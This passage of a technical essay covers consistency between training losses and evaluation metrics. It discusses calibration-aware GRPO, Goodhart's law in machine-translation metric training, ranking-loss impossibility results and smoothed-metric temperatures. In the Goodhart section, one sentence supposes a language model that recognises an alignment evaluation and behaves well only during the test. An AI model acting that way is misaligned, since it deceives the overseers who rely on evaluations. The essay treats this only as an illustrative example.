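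The partial AUC loss may explain little of the improvement, because a version with the ordinary average already beat the other methods. In one variant, the scores are likelihood ratios, which stay very close to 1 because training keeps each new policy near the old one. So at the chosen temperature of 1, the loss should give all wrong answers to a question almost the same weight.

In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (April 2026), Wang, Lou and colleagues applied the theory of consistency to language models' confidence in their answers. They measured confidence by the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, and calculated the AUC between right and wrong answers to the same question. During GRPO training, accuracy rose but this AUC fell, as wrong answers increasingly came with as much confidence as right ones.

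Their explanation starts from GRPO's gradient. Let $R_i$ be the reward of answer $i$, $\bar R$ the average reward of the $G$ answers in the group, and $\ell_i$ the model's confidence. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, as Wang and colleagues do,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}(R_i-\bar R)\,\nabla\ell_i=\frac1G\sum_{i<j}(R_i-R_j)\,(\nabla\ell_i-\nabla\ell_j)$$

Pairs with equal rewards contribute nothing. Every right–wrong pair gets the same weight, no matter how far the right answer is ahead or behind. This is the gradient of the linear loss, which is inconsistent with AUC. Inconsistency means only that minimizing the loss is not guaranteed to maximize AUC, so it does not prove that GRPO must lower AUC. The evidence for the decline comes from the training runs.

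Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO) substitutes the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-m/\tau})$, where $m$ is the right answer's confidence minus the wrong answer's. With $\tau=0.5$, the setting for the larger model, the gradient is about seven times as large when the wrong answer is ahead by 1 as when the right answer is ahead by 1. CAPO also discards right answers to which the original model assigns very low probability, treating them as likely lucky guesses, and wrong answers to which it assigns very high probability, treating them as likely near misses.

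Wang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math on 20,000 problems. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, the larger model's AUC was 0.79 with CAPO and 0.54 with GRPO, which is barely better than chance. The smaller model's AUC was 0.78 with CAPO and 0.63 with GRPO. Accuracy with CAPO was similar to or better than with GRPO.

The better ordering improved accuracy in two settings. When a program sampled 16 answers per problem and chose the final answer with the highest total confidence, the larger model's accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems rose from 33.3% with GRPO to 38.3% with CAPO, a difference of three problems out of 60. When models could decline questions on which their confidence was low, CAPO models were also right more often on the questions they answered.

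An ablation supports the choice of loss, since adding only the filter to GRPO did not improve AUC. But the logistic loss also needed the filter, and accuracy stalled or fell without it. The theorem applies to a fixed set of data, whereas a policy generates new answers as it learns, so the theorem motivates the method but does not guarantee the result. All the tests were in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and the labels contain little noise.

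## The case for keeping a metric out of training

Some researchers object to training a model to maximise a metric, even though consistency theorems show how to do it, because they see the metric as a measuring instrument. Training on a metric tends to raise its value whether or not the model improves in any other way, so a high value afterwards is weaker evidence that the model is good.

The objection to training on a metric applies Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975 for monetary policy. Its popular wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued in 1976 that achievement tests can show what pupils know under normal teaching but lose that value once the scores become the goal of the teaching.

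### How optimisation breaks a metric

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimisation can destroy the relationship between a metric and the goal it is meant to measure.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high score on an imperfect metric also selects for the metric's error. The item with the highest score is therefore usually both good and lucky. Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* uses height as a measure of basketball ability. Height helps, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, whose height the post gives as 6 feet 3 inches.

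Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leaves the range in which the metric and the aim agree. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, for example, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate.

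In causal Goodhart, the optimiser changes something that moves the metric but not the aim. A teacher who drills pupils in general test-taking skills raises their scores without teaching them the subject. A translation model can likewise learn the phrasing that a particular metric scores highly. Gradient descent on the metric can cause this because it changes the model in whatever way raises the score. Using the metric only to choose between finished models avoids this problem because it doesn't change them, though it still selects for noise in the metric.

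Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals, such as the people in a story from colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Another example would be a language model that recognised an alignment evaluation and behaved well only during the test.

### Picking the best of 100

Selection on noise is simple enough to calculate. Suppose each candidate model has a true quality $G$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The metric is $M=G+E$, where $E$ is independent normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected quality of a candidate with a metric value of $m$ is then

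$$\mathbb E[G\mid M=m]=\frac{m}{1+\sigma^2}$$

Let $c_n$ be the expected maximum of $n$ independent standard normal numbers. The metric has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$, so for the candidate with the highest metric value,

$$\mathbb E[M_{\text{best}}]=c_n\sqrt{1+\sigma^2},\qquad \mathbb E[G_{\text{best}}]=\frac{c_n}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

For 100 candidates, $c_n$ is 2.51. If the noise has the same variance as the quality, the winner's expected metric value is 3.55, of which 1.77 comes from quality and the rest from noise.

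| Candidates | Standard deviation of noise | Winner's expected metric | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5.45 | 2.72 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 2.52 | 2.50 |

Selection also weakens the metric's correlation with quality among the remaining candidates. With equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 across all candidates but 0.30 among those in the top 1% by the metric.

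It still makes sense to choose by the metric, because the candidate with the highest value also has the highest expected quality, and that expected quality keeps rising as the number of candidates grows. *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls this effect by far the most benign of the four. A developer who knows the size of the noise can correct for it, in this case by halving the winner's score.

That reassurance depends on the tail of the distribution of the metric's error, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. When large errors are common enough, further optimisation can be useless or even harmful. Suppose that one candidate in 100 also exploits a flaw that adds 10 to its metric value and nothing to its quality. The winner's expected quality is then about 1.0 with 10 candidates, 0.8 with 100 and 0.6 with 200, because a larger pool is more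 likely to contain such a candidate.

The case against optimising a metric is weaker when the noise is small, as when a program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, or when optimisation is light. With two candidates, the winner's metric value exceeds its quality by 0.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for 100 candidates. Using several metrics helps if their errors are independent. Averaging four metrics, each with a noise standard deviation of 1, halves the noise and raises the winner's expected quality from 1.77 to 2.24. An error that all four share would remain in the average.

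### BLEU as a training target

Machine translation has a long record of training on metrics, because the field has both automatic scores and regular human ratings. BLEU (2002) compares a translation with a human reference by counting the one- to four-word sequences they share. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a model that was first trained to give reference translations a high probability. Google's engineers argued that this objective does not reflect BLEU, so they refined the model with reinforcement learning.

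BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so the reward was a relative of it called GLEU:

$$\mathrm{GLEU}=\min\!\left(\frac{\text{shared sequences}}{\text{sequences in output}},\ \frac{\text{shared sequences}}{\text{sequences in reference}}\right)$$

If the reference is "the cat sat down", the incomplete output "the cat sat" gets a GLEU score of 0.6. "The cat took a seat" gets only 0.21, although it means the same as the reference. Training used the policy gradient, with the mean GLEU of 15 sampled translations as the baseline, and kept the original objective with a small weight.

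The engineers then asked people to rate French translations of 500 English sentences on a scale from 0 to 6. Both neural systems in the comparison were ensembles of eight models.

| System | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | | 4.82 |

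Reinforcement learning raised BLEU by 0.81 points but hardly changed the human rating. Between the phrase-based system and the first neural one, the rating had risen by about 0.18 per BLEU point. At that rate, reinforcement learning should have added 0.14. The engineers suggested three possible reasons: too few sentences, a BLEU gain too small for people to notice, and a mismatch between BLEU and quality. Without a standard error for the ratings, the experiment can't separate these explanations, and it doesn't show that the translations got worse. The engineers still left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data because of this result.

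### Learned metrics as training targets

Newer metrics such as COMET, BLEURT and MetricX are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. Gehrmann's *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) recounts how rewards based on word overlap led models to produce disfluent text with high scores, and how metrics that compare meaning greatly reduced this problem. Training on such metrics is now common. Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes reinforcement learning with several of them at once.

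The 2025 translation competition at WMT, an annual conference, tested how well such gains hold up with human judges. One entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, was trained using the learned metric xCOMET and GEMBA, which prompts a language model to grade translations. The automatic ranking, which also used versions of xCOMET and GEMBA, placed it first in all but one language pair. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human judges often ranked it lower. In each language pair below, it came first in the automatic ranking.

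| Language pair | Its human score (0–100) | Best machine system's human score | Its place with human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| English to Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 | 2–4 |
| English to Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 | 5–6 |
| English to Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 11–16 |

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that training on metrics may explain the difference. They found similar drops for other systems, at least some of which used metrics in training or to choose among outputs. Egyptian Arabic is weaker evidence than it looks, because nine of the 18 machine systems scored below 4 there. The automatic metrics evidently missed something the judges cared about there, whether or not a system had trained on them. Judges also rated Shy-hunyuan-MT highly, placing it first in ten language pairs within the category that restricts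 entrants' resources.

*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment that isolates the effect of the metric. A model produced 20 translations of each sentence, and the one most similar to the rest, according to a chosen metric, was kept. The table shows the results for English to Chinese. The chrF score, like BLEU, measures overlap with a reference translation.

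| Metric used to choose | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

Each learned metric rose when it was used to choose the translations, while the overlap scores fell by about four or five points. The translations didn't necessarily get worse, because overlap scores penalise good paraphrases and earlier studies found that people prefer translations chosen this way. But the metric used to choose the translations overstated the gain. Pombal and colleagues found the same distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings.

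Lighter use of a metric did less damage. Pombal and colleagues used the learned metric CometKiwi only to select training examples. The resulting model scored higher than one trained on randomly chosen examples on all nine metrics they checked, including BLEU, which rose from 21.7 to 26.2.

Reinforcement learning can also expose flaws that are rare in ordinary translations. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied metrics that score a translation without a reference. MetricX gave a fluent Korean translation −2.36 on a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (best), even though the task was to translate an English sentence into Chinese. Training on such scores amplified the flaws, and in some languages the model learned to repeat the source sentence instead of translating it.

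Liu and colleagues changed the reward to give −25 to any output in the wrong language, and added a term for how completely the words of the source and the translation correspond. Across 1,414 language directions, the average grade from Gemini 3 Flash, a language model not used in the reward, rose from 57.3 to 67.0, and a version of BLEU rose from 17.3 to 19.5. So once the researchers had found and fixed the reward's flaws, it improved translations by measures outside it. Direct Quality Optimization, a method in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, also trains on a learned quality metric, and human evaluation confirmed its gains.

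Combining metrics protects only against flaws that they don't all share. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) inserted seven types of error into reference translations and recorded how eight metrics responded. The newer learned metrics were more robust than their predecessors, but none of the eight detected errors in names, so an average of all eight would miss them too. Errors in names reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs among nine translation systems.

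### Which metric to reserve

Developers who train on metrics reply that every training signal is some metric. Ordinary likelihood training maximises the log-probability of the reference translations, which is also a score, and a reward model does the same job as a learned translation metric. Gehrmann shows how close reward models and translation metrics are. On a set of difficult English–Chinese comparisons from a reward-model benchmark, CometKiwi, a 550-million-parameter translation metric from 2022, agreed with human ratings 86% of the time, compared with 80% for the much larger GPT-4o. If every training signal is a metric, developers can't avoid training on one, and the practical choice is which metric to reserve for checking the result.

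*Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends optimising one metric and using a second, with independent errors, to estimate the true value. A second metric of the same kind is a poor choice because its errors can be correlated with those of the first. In the example with 100 candidates, a second metric with independent errors would correctly give the winner 1.77 on average. If the two metrics' errors have a correlation of $r$, that average becomes $1.77\,(1+r)$. Pombal and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.75 between the COMET and BLEURT scores of individual translations. Under the equal-variance assumption, that implies $r=0.5$, so the second metric would give the winner 2.66 on average, overstating its quality by half.

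*In the Blind* (2026) shows the value of an independent check. Its pipeline used reference-free metrics to choose among 80,063 machine translations and build references for 16 language pairs. At first it selected many fluent translations in the wrong language, until a language check removed them. The paper acknowledges that its evaluation is mostly circular, because most of the quality scores for the finished references came from the same metrics that had selected them. The exception was a comparison with new human judgements for six pairs. Translation systems were ranked about as accurately with the machine-made references as with a human reference, with rank correlations to the human ranking of 0.83 and 0.82.

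Developers who keep the metric closest to their aim out of training have to train on a worse one. Translation researchers can usually accept this because human ratings are too slow and expensive to use at every training step anyway. The choice is harder for reward models, which a policy can also over-optimise, and for alignment evaluations, where a better measurement may not exist.

A reserved metric becomes less reliable each time developers use it to choose between models. If they train 100 models and keep the one that scores highest on the reserved metric, that model's score is inflated because the selection favours models that scored well partly by chance. WMT's organisers limit this problem by collecting new texts and new human ratings for each competition.

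## Ranking metrics for which no such guarantee exists

Several simple convex losses are consistent with AUC, so minimising any of them with unlimited data also maximises the metric. NDCG has consistent convex losses too. Average precision, expected reciprocal rank and pairwise disagreement have none if the model gives each item a single score and sorts by it. A developer who wants a guarantee for one of these three metrics has to use a non-convex loss, change what the model outputs, or show that the data are easier than the worst case.

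The difficulty comes from noisy labels. *On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility* (Calauzènes and Usunier, 2020) gives the example of a search for "jaguar", where some people want the car and others the animal. The best ordering for such a query has the highest average metric over everyone who types it, so it depends on a whole distribution of labels.

Suppose the search engine has two pages about the car and one about the animal. Of every 13 users, eight want the car and find both car pages relevant, and five want the animal and find only the animal page relevant.

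### Why NDCG has consistent losses

As in the derivation of ApproxNDCG, write NDCG as a sum over items with labels $y_i$, ranks $r_i$ and largest possible DCG $Z(y)$. The ranks don't depend on which user is searching, so the average over users affects only the gains:

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{NDCG}]=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{u_i}{\log_2(1+r_i)},\qquad u_i=\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{2^{y_i}-1}{Z(y)}\right]$$

The sum is largest when the items are sorted by $u_i$ in decreasing order. *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2013) shows that a loss is consistent with NDCG exactly when minimizing it puts the items in this order.

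Regression meets that condition because the squared error between a score and a random target is lowest, on average, when the score equals the target's mean. Training each score to predict its item's normalised gain therefore leads to $u_i$. A pairwise loss also works if it compares each item with all the others and weights those comparisons by that item's normalised gain. With the logistic function, the best scores are then $\ln u_i$, which rank the items in the same order as $u_i$.

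Normalisation changes the best order here. $Z$ is 1.63 for users who want the car, because two pages are relevant to them, and 1 for the others. Each car page therefore has $u=(8/13)/1.63=0.377$ and the animal page has $u=5/13=0.385$, so the animal page should come first for NDCG, although fewer people want it. DCG leaves out $Z$, so the car pages should come first for it, with expected gains of 0.62 against 0.38. A regression on raw gains is consistent with DCG but would give the wrong order for NDCG in this example.

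### A three-item preference cycle

People often find it easier to compare two items than to grade a whole list. The usual metric for such data is pairwise disagreement, the number of judgements that a ranking reverses. Dividing this number by the total number of judgements and subtracting the result from one gives preference accuracy, apart from differences in how ties are treated.

Suppose four judges compare three items. One judge ranks them A, B, C, and the other three say only that C is better than A. The majority preferences then form a cycle, because A beats B by one judgement to none, B beats C by one to none, and C beats A by three to one.

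| Order | Judgements reversed |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 |
| A, C, B | 4 |
| B, A, C | 4 |
| B, C, A | 2 |
| C, A, B | 2 |
| C, B, A | 3 |

A single score per item cannot represent the cycle, because if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. Every ranking therefore reverses at least one majority. The two best rankings each reverse one of the weaker majorities, but one puts B first and the other puts it last.

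Convex losses fail on this example because the loss at the average of two sets of scores is never higher than the average of their losses. Scores of 0, 2 and 1 for A, B and C give the first of the two best orders, and scores of 1, 0 and 2 give the second. Their average is 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which gives the order C, B, A and reverses three judgements. The logistic loss has its minimum at scores of −0.23, 0 and 0.23, which give the same order.

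Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari (2012), in *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking*, turn this observation into a proof that covers every convex loss. A tiny change in the proportions of the judgements can make either of the two best orders the only best one, so a consistent loss must come arbitrarily close to its minimum at some scores in each order. If the loss is convex, it stays just as low along the straight line between those two sets of scores. B's score starts above C's on this line and ends below it, so the two are equal at some point. A tie can be broken either way, so two of the best orders would have to be identical except for a swap of B and C in adjacent positions. The table contains no such pair, so no convex loss is consistent.

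### Hardness, and failures with little noise

Duchi and colleagues had already given a different argument, based on computing time. For long lists, finding the order with the least expected disagreement is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Computers can minimise most convex functions quickly to any chosen accuracy. Expected disagreement takes only finitely many values on a given list, so some fixed accuracy would be enough to identify a best order. Minimising a consistent convex loss would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly, which is impossible if P ≠ NP, an assumption the three-item proof does not need.

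Hardness concerns the worst case, but ordinary pairwise losses can fail even when the preferences contain no cycles. Duchi and colleagues define a low-noise condition that rules cycles out. If A beats B and B beats C on balance, then A must beat C by at least the sum of the other two margins. They prove that even under this condition, no loss that sums a convex function of the score differences, weighted by the strength of each stated preference, is consistent in general. Requiring a larger score gap for a stronger preference does not fix this.

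An example with 120 comparisons shows how this happens. A beats C in 60 and loses in 40, B beats C in all 18 of their comparisons, and A beats B in both of theirs. The margins are 20, 18 and 2, so the low-noise condition holds. The best order is A, B, C, which reverses 40 judgements. Minimising the logistic loss gives scores of 0.48 for A, 2.25 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first and reverses 42 judgements. The 40 judgements against A keep its score close to C's. C never beats B, so the loss on their comparisons keeps falling as B's score rises, and the two judgements for A over B are too few to keep B below A.

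AUC does not have this problem because its pairs are derived from each item's probability of being positive, and the log-odds of those probabilities are optimal scores for every pair at once. Pairwise comparisons collected without this structure may not fit any single set of scores.

### Average precision and expected reciprocal rank

Average precision (AP) applies to lists with binary labels. For each relevant item, it takes the share of relevant items at that position or above, and then averages these shares. Expected reciprocal rank (ERR) models a user who reads from the top and stops at the first satisfying page:

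$$\mathrm{ERR}=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{R_k}{k}\prod_{j<k}(1-R_j)$$

Here $R_k$ is the probability that the page in position $k$ satisfies the user. With binary labels, $R_k$ is ½ for a relevant page and 0 for an irrelevant one. A second page on the same subject adds little to ERR because the first may already have satisfied the user.

The jaguar example gives the following averages over the 13 users.

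| Order | NDCG | ERR | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, car, animal | 0.808 | 0.449 | 0.744 |
| Car, animal, car | 0.809 | 0.455 | 0.705 |
| Animal, car, car | 0.811 | 0.397 | 0.744 |

ERR is highest when the animal page is between the two car pages, because each group then finds a relevant page early. But the car pages always have the same labels, so a regression gives them the same score and can only place the animal page above both or below both. Other convex losses fail for the reason given in the cycle example. Either car page can come first, so there are two best orders. A line from the scores for one to the scores for the other must pass through a point where the car pages tie, and no order with the car pages side by side is best.

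The orders with the best AP keep the car pages together and put the animal page first or last. Moving the animal page from one end to the other passes through the order with the worst AP in the table. NDCG rises with each step the animal page moves up.

Calauzènes and Usunier (2020) proved that a metric has a consistent convex loss if and only if, for every distribution of labels, one can get from any best order to any other by swapping adjacent items, with every order along the way also being best. When this holds, plain regression on a suitable number per item is also consistent. The table lists these numbers for common metrics.

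| Metric | What each item's score should predict |
|---|---|
| Precision at $K$ | the 0-or-1 label |
| AUC within each list | the label divided by the number of positive–negative pairs |
| DCG@$K$ | the gain |
| NDCG@$K$ | the gain divided by the largest possible DCG@$K$ |
| Spearman correlation | $n$ minus the item's true rank |
| AP, ERR, pairwise disagreement | no such number exists |

With unlimited data and an unrestricted scorer, elaborate convex losses can't solve any ranking task that regression can't. Calauzènes and Usunier conclude that designers should justify such losses by how little data they need rather than by how well they fit a particular metric. Some losses designed as convex upper bounds on average precision, for instance, are inconsistent with it.

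### Giving up convexity

Smoothed metrics are not convex, so the impossibility proof doesn't apply to them. Calauzènes and Usunier show that, for every ranking metric they consider, the metric's average over random orderings from the Plackett–Luce distribution is consistent with the metric itself. This average can't exceed the metric's value for the best ordering, and it gets close only if nearly all the probability falls on the best orderings. Larger score differences concentrate the probability, so the temperature can stay fixed.

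Calauzènes and Usunier prove that for metrics without a suitable number per item, every consistent loss with bounded values and a bounded slope has local optima where training can get stuck, for some range of label distributions. For example, suppose slightly more than five in 13 users want the animal and the rest want the car. The best order for AP is then animal, car, car, but a model that starts from car, car, animal has to lower AP before it can raise it.

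In experiments with random label distributions over eight items, ERR had several local optima for nearly 70% of the distributions, and as many as 23 for some. With four items, a quarter of the inferior local optima fell short of the best order by more than 10% of the difference between the best and worst orders. Gradient descent on the smoothed ERR and AP got stuck in some runs. Starting with all scores near zero worked best.

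Sudden changes in the best order also cause problems. When the share of users who want the animal rises above 5/13, the best order for AP switches from animal last to animal first. Scores that change gradually with the query must pass through near-ties, where the smoothed metric includes the worse orders. Calauzènes and Usunier prove that, for some data, approaching the minimum requires scorers that respond more and more steeply to their input.

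### How many numbers a convex loss would need

Another option is to keep the loss convex but let the model output more than one number per item. Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014), in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, ask how many numbers per list the model would need to output if we could use any rule to turn them into a ranking.

For NDCG, the $n$ averages $u_i$ determine the expected value of every ordering, so $n$ numbers are enough. AP depends on which items are relevant together. It can be written as

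$$\mathrm{AP}=\sum_{i\le k}\frac{y_i\,y_k}{|y|}\cdot\frac{1}{\max(r_i,r_k)}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of relevant items. Its expected value therefore depends on an average for every pair of items, and one for each item alone, which makes $n(n+1)/2$ in total. *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates* (2018) cites a proof by Ramaswamy and Agarwal that at most two of these are redundant. Pairwise disagreement needs an average for each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs.

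Ramaswamy and Agarwal prove that no convex loss can work with many fewer numbers. At the minimum of a convex loss on $d$ numbers, the upward and downward pushes on each number cancel, which gives $d$ equations that the label distribution must satisfy. If $d$ is small, many distributions satisfy the same equations, so they share a minimum and the model produces the same ranking for all of them. But when every set of labels is equally likely, all rankings tie, and small changes to the distribution in different directions make different rankings best. With too few numbers, some of these changed distributions share a minimum even though no single ranking is best for all of them.

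For a list of 100 items, a model needs at most 100 outputs for NDCG, about 5,050 for AP, and about 4,950 for pairwise disagreement. Even after the model has learned the preference for every pair, finding the ranking with the least disagreement is NP-hard.

### Softmax losses and NDCG

Recent papers describe the softmax loss as aligned with NDCG. With binary labels, the expected loss is lowest when each item's softmax probability is proportional to its probability of being relevant. Sorting items by that probability maximises DCG, so the loss is consistent with DCG.

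The softmax loss is not always consistent with NDCG. In the jaguar example, it puts the car pages first, which gives an NDCG of 0.808 instead of 0.811. Dividing each user's labels by $Z$ before training corrects this. If every list has the same number of relevant items, $Z$ is constant and no correction is needed.

Computing the softmax over millions of items is slow. Pu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence*, replace the loss with squared losses derived from its second-order Taylor expansion around zero. Despite the title, the main theorem concerns DCG. It bounds the shortfall in DCG by a constant times the square root of the excess loss. The proof starts from a bound for a model that estimates each item's probability of relevance $p_i$ as $f_i$:

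$$\mathrm{DCG}^*-\mathrm{DCG}(f)\le\sqrt{2\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\log_2^2(1+k)}}\ \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-p_i)^2}$$

For ten items the first factor is 2.23, so a total squared error of 0.01 still allows a DCG shortfall of 0.22.

The theorem assumes binary labels, equal weights for all examples, and a model that can represent the best scorer. Pu and colleagues warn that weighting relevant and irrelevant items differently, which is common in practice, may break consistency. A single weight $w$ for all relevant items preserves the order under an ordinary squared loss with targets of 0 and 1, because the score that minimizes the loss, $wp/(wp+1-p)$, still rises with $p$. Weights that vary from item to item can change the order. In experiments on recommendation and link prediction, the new losses ranked items about as well as softmax or better, and training converged faster.

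Pu, Lian and Chen (2026) extend their earlier analysis to related losses in *Is Softmax Loss all you need?* They prove that sparsemax and entmax, which give low-scoring items a probability of exactly zero, are also consistent with DCG for binary labels. Among the faster approximations to softmax, the Taylor version is consistent, hierarchical softmax is not, and methods that sample irrelevant items are consistent only in the limit of many samples.

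Pu and colleagues compared the losses on three recommendation datasets and found that losses with equal guarantees performed differently. The sparse losses were competitive in a simple matrix factorisation model but did much worse than softmax in a sequence model and a graph-based model. They also needed smaller learning rates.

The researchers attribute this to missing gradients. For scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.3, softmax gives probabilities of 0.48, 0.43 and 0.09, while sparsemax gives 0.55, 0.45 and 0. The gradient for each score is its probability minus its label. If the third item is irrelevant, its label is 0, so its gradient is 0 under sparsemax, which leaves its score unchanged, and 0.09 under softmax, which lowers it further.

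### Choosing a loss when the metric has no convex one

A developer who has to report AP or ERR should first check whether the items' labels depend on one another. *Beyond Surrogates* (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026) finds that when binary labels are drawn independently for each item, NDCG, AP and AUC all have the same best orderings, which rank items from most to least likely to be relevant.

Swapping two neighbouring items in a ranking changes the metric only if exactly one of them is relevant. If the items' relevance is independent, the relevant one is more often the item with the higher probability of relevance, so putting that item first improves the metric on average. Duchi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for ERR, including for graded labels. The jaguar example violates independence because the two car pages are always relevant together and never when the animal page is.

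If independence is a reasonable approximation, a loss that trains the model to rank by probability of relevance is a sound choice for all these metrics. The metrics can still differ widely for an imperfect model, which may have a high AUC but rank a wrong answer first.

If the labels depend on one another, the developer can train on a smoothed version of the metric from several starting points and keep the model that does best on validation data. For pairwise comparisons, Duchi and colleagues recommend combining many people's judgements about a query into a relevance score for each item, then training with a loss that is consistent for those scores. This makes the problem tractable, but it changes the target. In the cycle example, scoring each item by its wins minus its losses gives C a score of 1, B a score of 0 and A a score of −1. Ranking the items C, B, A by these scores reverses three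 judgements, while two other orders reverse only two.

An inconsistent convex loss may also be good enough. The theorems prove that it fails for some distribution of labels, but not how often such distributions occur or how far the metric then falls below its best possible value. In the jaguar example, sorting by probability of relevance gives an ERR of 0.449, only 1.4% below the best possible value. A developer can estimate the gap on real data by training one model with a convex loss and another with a smoothed metric, then comparing their scores on the exact metric for validation queries, especially ambiguous ones.

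## Whether a closer approximation raises the metric

In several experiments, a coarser approximation of the metric, or even a loss built from a different metric, led to a better score on the metric itself. Lowering the temperature brings the smoothed metric closer to the exact one, but the temperature also controls the gradient. These results suggest that the inaccurate soft ranks that *Optimize What You Evaluate With* criticises are not the main problem with smoothed metrics.

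### The trade-off set by the temperature

Smoothed AUC replaces each comparison with a sigmoid of the margin $m$. The gradient for one pair is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial m}\,\sigma\!\left(\frac m\tau\right)=\frac1\tau\,\sigma\!\left(\frac m\tau\right)\left(1-\sigma\!\left(\frac m\tau\right)\right)$$

For a pair misordered by 1 point, the gradient's magnitude is 0.197 at $\tau=1$ and about 0.00000004 at $\tau=0.05$, so the model barely learns from that pair when the approximation is closer.

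As with ApproxNDCG, a low temperature concentrates the gradient on nearly tied pairs. About 95% of the sigmoid's rise from 0 to 1 happens where the two scores are within $3.7\tau$ of each other, which is 3.7 points at $\tau=1$ and 0.18 points at $\tau=0.05$. The gradient on a misordered pair is largest when the temperature is about 0.65 times the gap between the two scores. No single temperature therefore suits all pairs, since one misordered by 3 points needs a much higher temperature than one misordered by 0.1.

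Low temperatures also make the gradient noisier, as Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski warn. If the margins are spread evenly over a wide range, the average slope per pair is the same at every temperature, but at a low temperature all of it comes from a few nearly tied pairs. The variance then grows roughly in proportion to $1/\tau$, so lowering $\tau$ from 1 to 0.05 would need about 20 times as many pairs for an equally reliable gradient.

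The two scorers from the earlier example illustrate the tradeoff in this choice. Scorer A has a better AUC than scorer B but narrower margins.

| Temperature | Smoothed AUC of A | Smoothed AUC of B | Gradient on each pair that B misorders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.805 | 0.800 | 0.0009 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.80 | $2\times10^{-20}$ |
| Exact AUC | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |

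At $\tau=1$, the smoothed metric ranks the wrong scorer higher by a wide margin. The ranking becomes correct when $\tau$ falls to just above 0.05, where the gradient on B's errors is already about 250 times weaker than at $\tau=1$. At $\tau=0.01$, the smoothed metric matches the true one almost exactly, but a model that had reached B would stay there.

### Two temperature sweeps

A language-model experiment shows the same trade-off. In *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) trained a model with half a billion parameters on prompts that each had eight graded responses, using smoothed NDCG as the loss. Each response's score was a constant $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model.

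They varied $\beta$ and kept the steepness of the sigmoid fixed. Only the product of the two affects ApproxNDCG, so the table restates the results as a temperature sweep. The win rate is the share of 1,968 test prompts on which a judge model preferred the trained model's response to the original model's.

| ApproxNDCG temperature | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
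| Win rate (%) | 55.6 | 58.7 | 61.5 | 60.0 | 58.7 | 56.6 |

Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain, but the win rate clearly falls on both sides. NeuralNDCG follows the same pattern on its own temperature scale, with win rates of 59.6%, 63.9%, 64.3% and 58.4% at temperatures of 100, 20, 10 and 2.

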